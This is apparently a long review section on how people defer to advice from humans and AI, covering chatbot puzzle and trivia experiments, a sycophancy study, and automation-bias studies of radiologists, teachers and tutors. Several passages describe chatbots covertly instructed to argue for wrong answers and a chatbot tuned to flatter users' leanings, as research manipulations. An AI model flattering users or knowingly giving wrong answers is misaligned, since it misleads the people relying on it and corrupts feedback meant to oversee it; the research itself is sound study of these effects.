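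The weaker players had more reason to follow advice, so it would be wrong to call them gullible. An adviser who is equally likely to be right 75% or 15% of the time is right 45% of the time on average, which is much better than the weaker players' own 31.2% but only slightly better than the stronger players' 41.8%. Neither group seemed able to tell good advice from bad without knowing who gave it, so a weaker player facing an unknown adviser adopted more right answers and more wrong ones.

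Seeing the master's answers raised both groups' scores by 9.6 percentage points, from 32.9% to 42.5% for the weaker players and from 41.2% to 50.8% for the stronger players. Bouacida and colleagues calculated that the weaker players would have gained a further 30 points, and the stronger players a further 22, if they had followed an adviser whenever the adviser was more likely to be right than they were. The weaker players therefore achieved about 24% of the possible gain, and the stronger players about 30%.

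The weaker players followed advice somewhat more overall, but they also lost the most by ignoring good advice, because they needed help much more often and their extra willingness to follow was too small to make up for it. Making them more suspicious of all advice would protect them from the casual player's advice, but they would lose even more by ignoring the master's.

The researchers had not planned to calculate missed gains, because they did not expect players to ignore so much advice. The difference between 30 and 22 points is statistically significant when both treatments are combined (p = 0.015) but not in either treatment alone. Their preregistered test found no significant evidence that advice narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger players, but the sample was too small to reliably detect anything other than a large effect.

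It is also unclear why the weaker players held back from taking advice. Their ratings already showed that they were weaker, so ignorance of this is an unlikely reason. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence or a preference for control, though scores on a questionnaire about the desire for control did not predict who kept their answers. The causation may also be reversed, with players earning higher ratings because they use advice well in training.

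Anyone who saw only the players' final answers would greatly underestimate how differently the weaker and stronger players treated the advice. When an unknown adviser's answer conflicted with their own, the weaker players switched to it nearly twice as often as the stronger ones. But the stronger players had agreed with the adviser more often to begin with. The published rates, when combined, show that the weaker players ended up agreeing with the adviser on about 47% of positions and the stronger players on about 42%.

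### What carries over to AI advice

Researchers often use the judge-advisor method to study AI advice too, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where participants made predictions about people from their profiles. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) cites growing evidence that people use AI advice as much as human advice. People will therefore probably also hold on to their own first answer when the advice comes from AI, at least when they have a first answer.

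In judge-advisor experiments, people answer a question themselves before they see advice, but many chatbot users ask before forming an opinion. Bouacida and colleagues note that it is unclear whether answering first makes people take more advice or less. It may anchor them to their own answer, but people who see the advice first sometimes deliberately choose something slightly different. The under-reliance found in these experiments may therefore be partly due to having people answer first.

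The adviser's quality may matter more than whether it is human. For many questions, a current chatbot is more like the master than the casual player, and the weaker players did not follow the master more often than the stronger ones did. But the published rates combine the master's right and wrong answers, so they don't show what matters most for feedback, which is who followed him on the 25% of positions he got wrong.

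Most of these experiments gave participants advice whether they wanted it or not. Outside the laboratory, asking a colleague for advice takes up the colleague's time and may mean admitting ignorance. Bouacida and colleagues point to a workplace mentoring programme in which less able workers were reluctant to sign up. A chatbot is available at any hour, and nobody else needs to know about the question. This could attract people who avoid human mentors, so the less able might consult AI more even though they consult people less. But chatbots may also remove a reason to follow advice. Schultze and colleagues discuss the possibility that people accept some advice only to avoid offending the adviser, and few people worry about offending a chatbot.

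Chatbots also present their advice much better than the advisers in these experiments, who usually gave only a number or a tick on an answer sheet. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared chatbot answers to everyday personal problems with the top-voted replies on Reddit, and ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. A second study found that human advice could compete once someone had polished it, which suggests that some of the chatbots' advantage came from the writing. Good writing might persuade people to follow wrong answers as well as right ones, which experiments with bare numbers cannot measure.

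People can also like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who discussed a donation with a chatbot, people who discussed it with a human and people who received no advice. Participants preferred the chatbot's advice, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Only 64% of those advised by a human believed they were talking to one, though the main results were the same when the analysis included only those who did. How much to give is a matter of values, so the study is weak evidence about deference on questions of fact.

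## Experiments in which the public gets AI advice

Judge-advisor experiments make people answer before they see any advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead let people use a chatbot before answering, as they would at home. Across three studies, 1,372 people each tried seven reasoning puzzles, and most had a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside the puzzles. Those with the chatbot could ignore it or ask it anything, and they typed their own final answers. They did not know that hidden instructions made the chatbot give arguments for the right answer on some puzzles and for a wrong answer on others, chosen at random.

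Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Whenever the chatbot was wrong, it gave the tempting answer with a short justification.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

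In Study 1, 121 people worked alone in a university laboratory and another 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and incorrect advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was correct and 31.5% of those on which it was incorrect. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

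The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the wrong advice changed people's answers. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make anyway, and people working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer may therefore have given it without the advice. The drop in accuracy, 14.3 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot. They consulted it on only 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, wrong advice lost them about 27 right answers per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528), more than half of the roughly 46 they would have had without it.

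For a developer who collects ratings, 79.8% is still the more relevant number, because raters also approve of mistakes they share with the AI. In signal detection theory, following 92.7% of right advice and 79.8% of wrong advice gives a discrimination $d'$ of about 0.62 and a very lenient response bias $c$ of about −1.14. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were much stricter, but they had answered before seeing the advice, and their figures cover only cases in which the AI contradicted them.

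Accepting most of the chatbot's answers was a reasonable policy in this experiment. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time, slightly less often than the chatbot, which was right half the time. People with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, so even this unreliable chatbot helped them a little.

Participants also had little reason to expect so many errors. A current chatbot would normally solve nearly all puzzles of this kind, and Study 1 gave people no feedback to show that this one was different. Their behaviour therefore probably reflects trust they had built up elsewhere.

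An experiment with a 50% error rate cannot show how many mistakes people would catch if mistakes were rare. They might catch fewer, as people did with consistently accurate machines in the review by Lyell and Coiera. It also cannot show which users would do better with a more accurate chatbot. Someone who accepts every answer scores 50% with this chatbot, but would score 95% with one that errs on one question in twenty, and would probably beat most sceptics.

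### Giving up "I don't know"

People can work out the answers to the puzzles, but there are many other questions they can't answer, and a useful rater would say so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether people still admit that they don't know when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

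The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up a wrong answer. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a wrong answer but give little evidence of how often people will get one.

The effect was largest in the second experiment, where people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time and people who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. In the other experiments, people without AI declined between 17% and 41% of the time, and people with AI declined at most 8% of the time.

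The advice also displaced knowledge that people already had. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with AI got 9.2% right. Since the advice was hardly ever correct, people with AI must have given up about two thirds of the right answers they would otherwise have given. The loss was similar in the puzzle experiment, though the subject matter was completely different.

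Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with the usual finding that people give advice too little weight. One likely reason for the difference is that their participants did not have to write down a first answer, so they had none to defend. People may also defer unusually readily on film trivia because few of them care about the answers.

In most of the experiments, people had to request the advice, so the results could depend on who asks. The last experiment displayed the advice automatically. Without money at stake, the share of declined answers fell from 35% to 1%, compared with a fall from 32% to 2% in an otherwise nearly identical experiment where people had to request the advice. Seeing an answer is therefore enough to produce the effect. But the comparison is a weak test of whether people who ask differ from those who don't, because almost everyone asked. People requested advice on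 an average of 5.3 of the six questions, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants left the chatbot closed nearly half the time.

These experiments cannot measure how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, because nearly all the advice was wrong. A person who accepts any answer and a person who accepts only plausible ones would look the same if the wrong answers were all plausible. Marcoccia and colleagues also compare groups, so their results do not show which people deferred most readily.

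### Rewards and feedback

People can judge AI advice better when they are paid for right answers and given feedback. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, 450 people had access to the chatbot. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%).

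These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.22 with rewards and feedback and 0.31 without them, while $c$ rose only from about −1.00 to −0.81. So rewards and feedback made people much better at telling right advice from wrong, and only slightly less inclined to follow advice overall. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have followed less of both the right and the wrong advice. They probably judged the advice better because they solved more of the puzzles themselves. Each person also got one puzzle without the chatbot, and the group with rewards and feedback solved it 64.2% of the time, against 42.4% for the others.

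Even so, the group with rewards and feedback followed more than half of the wrong advice it received. Shaw and Nave combined money and feedback in one treatment, so the study cannot separate their effects. Three of the film experiments tested the effect of money alone. In these, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

The money made people ask for advice less often. In one experiment, they asked on an average of 4.5 questions out of six, instead of 5.3. Among people with AI advice, the money also raised the share of right answers from 7–11% to 14–17%. By the same reasoning as before, they now gave up a little under half of the right answers they would have given without AI, instead of about two thirds. But they hardly became more willing to say that they did not know. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI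 advice would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but none of the three experiments supported this.

The larger improvement in the puzzle study suggests that feedback matters, but the two tasks are too different for a firm comparison. For example, someone who has not seen the film cannot work out the colour of a turtle by trying harder. Ordinary users who rate a chatbot are not paid for accuracy or told whether their own answers are right, so the groups without rewards probably resemble them more closely.

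### Confidence after using AI

Access to AI made people in these experiments more confident in their answers, so they may be less likely to hold back from rating advice because they feel unsure. In Study 1, people with the chatbot reported 77.0% confidence, against 65.3% for people working alone. If confidence is read as the share of puzzles they expected to have solved, people with the chatbot overrated themselves by about 26 percentage points and people working alone by about 20. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

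After each puzzle in Study 3, people rated their confidence in their answer, and they were about equally sure whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Still, a rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of a right answer. The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger on the film questions. Average confidence there was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, although people with AI were right only about a third as often.

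This problem also affects skilled people and people who know a lot about AI. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate their scores on reasoning problems they had solved with ChatGPT. People at all skill levels overrated themselves, and those with higher AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it, judged their scores less accurately. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants with higher AI literacy were also more likely to side with a chatbot against experts. Knowing about AI evidently does not ensure that people can tell when it is wrong, and a developer could not safely give more weight to feedback from people who seem confident or technically informed.

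### Taking advice and weighting it

People who receive advice on a numerical estimate decide whether to change their own estimate and, if so, by how much. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, separated these two decisions in a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka. Their 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles in which a person had written some, all or none of the text and GPT-2, an older language model, had written the rest. The students estimated the human-written share, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and then gave a final estimate.

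Students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.59 and other students' advice 0.33. On a scale where 1 means a perfect estimate, ChatGPT's advice averaged 0.721 and the students' advice 0.719, and the recipients' own first estimates were only slightly worse. If errors were independent, the best weight would have been around 0.5 in both groups. So students deferred a little too much to ChatGPT and clearly too little to one another.

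The label on the advice also mattered more than its quality in a follow-up. Students in 2025 gave a weight of 0.55 to estimates from experts in linguistics and 0.51 to those from ChatGPT, although the experts were somewhat less accurate and had no financial reason to try hard. These students reported using ChatGPT much more often than the earlier groups had, yet they gave its advice less weight than those groups did. Fu and Hanaki attribute this to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text. The groups may have differed in other ways, but people with more experience of a chatbot do not necessarily defer to it more.

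An average weight does not separate the decision to take the advice from the decision about how far to move. Comparing only the students who moved would not solve this, because they are not a random sample. A student who moves despite doubts differs from one who moves without hesitation. Economists often deal with this selection effect using a method named after James Heckman. It first estimates how likely each person is to take the advice on each question, then uses that estimate to correct the comparison of how far people move once they take it.

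With this correction, students were more likely to take advice that was far from their first estimate, but they moved a smaller share of the way towards it. Someone who guessed 40% would be more likely to react to advice of 90% than to advice of 50%, but would close a smaller fraction of the gap. The source of the advice and students' beliefs about which source was better affected both whether they took the advice and how far they moved. Most chatbot answers can't be partly adopted like this. A tenant who is told that the notice period is thirty days can accept or reject the answer, but would hardly average it with their own guess. The experiment's findings about whether people take advice therefore probably apply to chatbots better than its findings about how much weight they give it.

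### Frequent users and a flattering chatbot

Heavy users could be a special problem if they were also the easiest to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 American adults and 30 decisions, including investing money, dividing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Each person made ten of them. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their final choice.

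The experiment measures "divergence", the gap between the average final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Divergence rises if a chatbot pushes everyone further toward their initial leaning. The chatbot tended to take the user's side (62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning), but conversations with it narrowed the gap by about 0.22 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

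People who used AI tools at least weekly outside the experiment showed more narrowing than people who used them less (p = 0.02). They ended up further from their first inclinations after talking to the chatbot, so flattery did not mislead them more than it misled others. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users have learned to expect flattery and discount it. But frequent users may also defer more to chatbots. Either explanation would account for more narrowing, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

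The movement seems to have been mostly useful in this case. On tasks with a correct answer, a conversation with the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. But the chatbot did not deliberately give false answers, so the experiment cannot show whether frequent users would have noticed them.

The same people also rated their conversations, unlike participants in the puzzle and film experiments. Weekly users found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than less frequent users did, and 0.49 more enjoyable. Their higher ratings may be justified, because they also got more out of the conversations by the researchers' measure. Still, a developer who pooled everyone's ratings would get more praise from the people who use AI most.

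Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make people confident in their leanings. Of the considerations it raised, 77% supported the user's side, and the narrowing effect almost disappeared. Users rated this version slightly lower, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. So at these levels of flattery, ratings gave a weak incentive against more of it. That is reassuring about sycophancy, but chatbots can also mislead users with wrong answers that don't flatter them.

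### Trust, ability and liking for effort

Shaw and Nave measured several traits that might explain who follows wrong advice. After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their "need for cognition", or enjoyment of effortful thought. They also took a two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Participants couldn't use the chatbot during this test, which avoids the circularity of measuring ability by how often people reject wrong advice.

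The table shows how each trait relates to consulting the chatbot and following it. The numbers are odds ratios for a person one standard deviation above average on that trait. A value above 1 means the behaviour is more likely, and a value below 1 means it is less likely. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Trait | Consulting (Study 1) | Following wrong advice (Study 1) | Following advice (Study 2) | Adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it (all studies) |
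|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 2.51 | 4.36 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70* | 0.23 | 1.09* | 0.37 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74* | 0.84* | 0.46 |

Participants in Study 1 followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time on average, which is odds of about 4 to 1. For someone at that average, multiplying the odds by 0.23 would lower the rate to about 48%, and multiplying them by 3.47 would raise it to about 93%. These figures are rough because the statistical model also allows for other differences between people and puzzles.

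In Study 1, intelligence therefore seemed to protect people at least as much as trust endangered them. Study 2 appears to contradict this. Fluid intelligence predicted neither how often its 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle, used the chatbot nor how often they followed its advice. People who opened the chatbot at least twice scored 6.12 on the intelligence test, compared with 6.16 for those who opened it once or never. Trust still predicted both use and following.

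The two results on following advice may be compatible, because Study 2's analysis seems to combine right and wrong advice. If more intelligent people follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong, they can still follow advice as often overall as everyone else. On this reading, intelligence would help people tell right advice from wrong, while trust would mainly make them more willing to accept either.

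The pooled analysis of all three studies supports Study 1's finding that ability matters. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Higher fluid intelligence made correction more likely relative to adoption. Study 1 is part of the pool, so this is not an independent replication. And because correcting the chatbot requires solving the puzzle, some of the result may only confirm that people who do well on reasoning tests are good at reasoning puzzles.

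Trust had the largest effect in the pooled analysis, but how much larger depends on the measure. The odds ratio was 4.36 for trust and 2.7 for low intelligence (1 divided by 0.37), with overlapping margins of error. The difference is clearer when the analysis also includes puzzles on which people could have consulted the chatbot but did not. In that analysis, the gap between scores with a right and a wrong chatbot grew by a factor of 2.81 with each standard deviation of trust and 1.45 with each standard deviation of lower intelligence. This makes sense because trusting people opened the chatbot more often and believed it more.

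These numbers may overstate how well trust works as a predictor. Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, and someone who has just accepted a chatbot's answers may report trusting AI for that reason. Schultze and colleagues' results on self-rated competence suggest that the timing of such questions can matter a lot. A two-minute intelligence test is also a noisy measure of ability, which makes ability look less important than it is.

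Enjoying effortful thought was the weakest of the three predictors. People who enjoyed it more tended to use the chatbot less in Study 1, but among those who opened the chatbot, the trait did not reliably predict following wrong advice. Its effect became clear only in the pooled data. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites similar earlier evidence from Buçinca and colleagues that people high in this trait, called need for cognition, made better use of information from an AI. They also gained more from designs that force users to think before accepting an answer, although they presumably needed the help least.

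People who tend to leave decisions to others may also defer more to AI. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 people to separate facts about food from myths. Those with a stronger tendency to pass decisions on sought AI suggestions more and relied on them more, a pattern also seen with trust. They also spent less time reading the AI's explanations, while more vigilant people, who like to gather information before deciding, spent longer on them. Reading time is only an indirect sign of scrutiny, and relying on suggestions is harmful only when they are wrong.

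Of the three traits, trust is the best predictor of harmful deference, with ability second. Trust also matters more for feedback than its lead over ability suggests, because the effect of heavy use depends on a trait that makes people both ask for more advice and catch fewer errors. Trust did both in Study 1, while ability was clearly related only to catching errors. The correlations between the trait measures in that study were all small, between −0.19 and 0.18, so the trusting participants were not markedly less able than the rest. The people who used the chatbot most in these experiments were therefore about as able as the others but trusted it more.

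## Experiments with doctors, teachers and other professionals

The puzzle and film experiments tested people on questions outside their own work. Doctors, tutors and teachers are trained for their tasks, and catching mistakes is often part of their job, so they should be harder to mislead. Comparing beginners with experienced colleagues also roughly tests whether people who know less miss more of an AI's errors.

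In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

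| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. They all did badly when the suggestions were wrong, but the very experienced still rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced. The inexperienced were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that could send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

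The drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it includes the benefit of right ones. If these radiologists would have been right 60% of the time without AI, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong suggestions lowered it by 40. The true split is unknown. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

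The suggestions were also wrong on 30% of the 40 later mammograms, a high error rate for a system doctors are supposed to rely on. On average, inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of these images right and very experienced ones 71%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the averages would have been about 77% and 80%. With a more accurate AI, beginners would look nearly as good as experts in everyday performance figures, although they would still miss far more of the AI's errors.

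### Beginners and false alarms

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read the same scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The study used commercial software and its real mistakes, which included at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

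The three beginners rated sites where the AI raised a false alarm. Without AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 ratings (63.3%) that there was no aneurysm. With the AI's marks on the scan, they were certain in only 7 (23.3%). Three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certain ratings to 14, and three very experienced ones stayed at 19. With AI, the beginners also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these harmless findings, up from 9 without it.

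The beginners also gained the most from correct advice. They found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. The other two groups found at least 94% without help, so they had little to gain.

Some of these professionals may have deferred to the AI without believing it. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. If a developer recorded such a follow-up as agreement with the AI, it would look the same as one by a radiologist who wrongly believed the alarm.

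Doctors also make errors of omission when the AI misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers that the AI missed.

A more recent experiment suggests that training helps people tell right advice from wrong, rather than just making them suspicious. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, either right or deliberately wrong. Early-stage residents recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate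 was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

The residents also rated their confidence in each of the AI's estimates from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. So the advanced residents were better at telling when to trust the AI. However, the errors were large, at least 33 percentage points each. The residents also read a report of the findings instead of looking for them in an image, which probably made the errors easier to spot for anyone who knew the rules.

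The difference was smaller among radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Wrong feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Each participant saw three examinations, so the students would have seen about 70 wrong diagnoses in total and the qualified radiographers about 50. The difference between the groups may therefore be due to only a few answers.

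### Why the same people gain and lose the most

The earlier catch-rate formula used a person's unaided accuracy $p$ and the share $f$ of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. These two quantities also show how beginners can benefit most from right advice and suffer most from wrong advice. If $f$ is the same whether or not the AI is right, advice raises the person's accuracy by $(1-p)f$ on questions the AI gets right and lowers it by $pf$ on questions the AI gets wrong.

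A beginner who is right 60% of the time and switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements gains 32 percentage points of accuracy when the advice is right and loses 48 when it is wrong. An expert who is right 90% of the time and switches in 30% of disagreements gains 3 points and loses 27.

Low ability explains why the beginner gains more from correct advice, but not why the beginner loses more from wrong advice. If both people switched in half of all disagreements, wrong advice would lower the expert's score by 45 points and the beginner's by only 30, because the expert has more right answers to lose. Beginners lose more only if they also switch much more often than experts.

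Switching often can still be the right policy for them. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of questions and its mistakes are independent of the person's, advice changes average accuracy by

$$a(1-p)f - (1-a)pf = f(a-p).$$

Advice therefore helps anyone less accurate than the AI, and the more often they switch, the more it helps. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the beginner's accuracy rises by 16 percentage points and the expert's falls by 3. But the beginner catches only 12% of the AI's errors ($0.6 \times 0.2$), while the expert catches 63% ($0.9 \times 0.7$).

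### Trained people who reject good advice

In other experiments, training made people reject good advice without making them better at spotting bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI labelled each example as effective or not, and four of every 20 labels were wrong.

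When people saw only the AI's label, the tutors gave a wrong final answer on 20.6% of the examples that the AI had labelled correctly, compared with 13.4% for the lay participants. The tutors made fewer mistakes on the examples it had labelled wrongly (66.0% compared with 75.5%). Since most labels were right, the lay participants did slightly better overall.

These rates give a discrimination $d'$ of about 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the lay participants, so the two groups were about equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. But the tutors were less lenient, meaning more reluctant to agree with the AI, with a $c$ of about −0.62 compared with −0.90 for the lay participants. When the AI gave written reasons, the tutors followed more of both its right and its wrong labels.

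The tutors may not have had real expertise in the task, since without AI they judged 69.6% of the examples correctly, compared with 71.4% for the lay participants. They were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so the difference in leniency may have had more to do with age than with training.

Doctors have also discarded correct advice. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors who examined videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, first alone and then with AI. In 16% of all decisions, the AI was right but the doctor's final decision was wrong. The researchers reported that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported, and attributed this to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to trust algorithms.

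That finding rests on 11 decisions, five by experts and six by non-experts, and there were only four experts. Dislike of the AI is also a strange explanation for these cases, because the doctors had already reached the same answer as the AI. Some may simply have changed their minds on watching the video again. The published counts allow a fuller comparison:

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
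| Right before seeing the AI's output | 68% | 71% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 38% (70 of 183) | 28% (16 of 57) |
| Switched when they were right and the AI was wrong | 29% (15 of 52) | 28% (5 of 18) |
| Right after seeing the AI's output | 75% | 74% |

The experts corrected fewer of their own mistakes with the AI's help than the non-experts did, and were about as likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they showed no sign that they could tell good advice from bad. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the experts' reluctance protected them. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI, which was right in about 85% of these decisions.

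Other studies confirm that professionals often give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which professional radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and failed to realise the potential gains from its help. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. That is a mistake if both depend on the same features of an image, because agreement between them is then weaker evidence than it seems.

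In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In 339 cases, they missed a subtle collapse that the AI then correctly pointed out. They decided to order a CT scan in 211 of these cases but not in the other 128. The study included no wrong AI output, so it cannot show whether the physicians who ignored correct warnings would also have ignored false ones.

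### Teachers and a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experienced people treat a mistake differently when they think an AI made it. They recruited 1,339 Greek schoolteachers with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw one of two versions of a student's exercise, scored 5 out of 10, and decided what grade it deserved. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which the teachers could work out from a checklist that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and the rest read that an algorithm had.

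A teacher who left the score at 5 would be 3 points off whether the fair grade was 8 or 2. When the fair grade was 8, teachers were 1.4 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given the score, and 1.6 if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased their error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the fair grade was 2, teachers were 1.9 points off with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

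The teachers therefore left much of the error uncorrected, regardless of who they were told had made it. The AI label led them to leave more of it uncorrected only when the score was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Enthusiasm for AI probably doesn't explain this, because the teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all.

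Teaching experience did not significantly change the effect of the label. This may be because the checklist had already identified the errors, so the teachers only had to be willing to overrule the score. Experience may help more when people have to find the errors themselves, as the radiologists did.

The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or rated their own technological skills highly, and no significant effect on teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or rated their skills lower. But the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. The effects also measure how much extra leeway each group gave to an AI, not how accurately the teachers graded.

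### Measuring ability directly

Most of these experiments use job titles or years of training as a proxy for ability. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, tested ability separately. Their 120 medical students answered ten practice questions, then decided which medicine to prescribe in 20 cases, first alone and then with advice from ChatGPT. They could choose two medicines although only one was right, so the researchers could measure overprescribing.

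Students who did better on the practice questions were less likely to adopt the AI's advice. Adoption was about 6 percentage points lower for each additional right answer. This may not show that able people defer less, because the measure counts only students who changed their answer to match the AI's. Someone who had already chosen the same medicine as the AI and kept it counted as not adopting the advice. Able students would agree more often from the start with an AI that is usually right, so they would have fewer opportunities to adopt its advice.

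Wang and colleagues also used a measure that counts people as rejecting the advice only if they stuck to a different answer. With this measure, the drop was about 0.3 points per practice question and was not statistically significant. Ability could make little difference because almost everyone deferred. When a student's first answer did not include the AI's choice, the final answer included it about 91% of the time. Students could add the AI's medicine to their own, which probably made it easier to accept.

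A much larger experiment found no reliable link between professionals' ability and how much AI helped them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited. Radiologists who made larger errors on their own did not consistently benefit more either.

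Yu and colleagues also showed how easily a study can find a false link between low skill and benefit from AI. Suppose a radiologist of average skill has a bad day when reading 30 X-rays alone, then reads the same X-rays with AI on an ordinary day. She will look like a weak radiologist whom the AI helped a lot, even if she ignored it. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad or good results to be followed by more typical ones. To avoid this error, the researchers measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to benefit significantly more.

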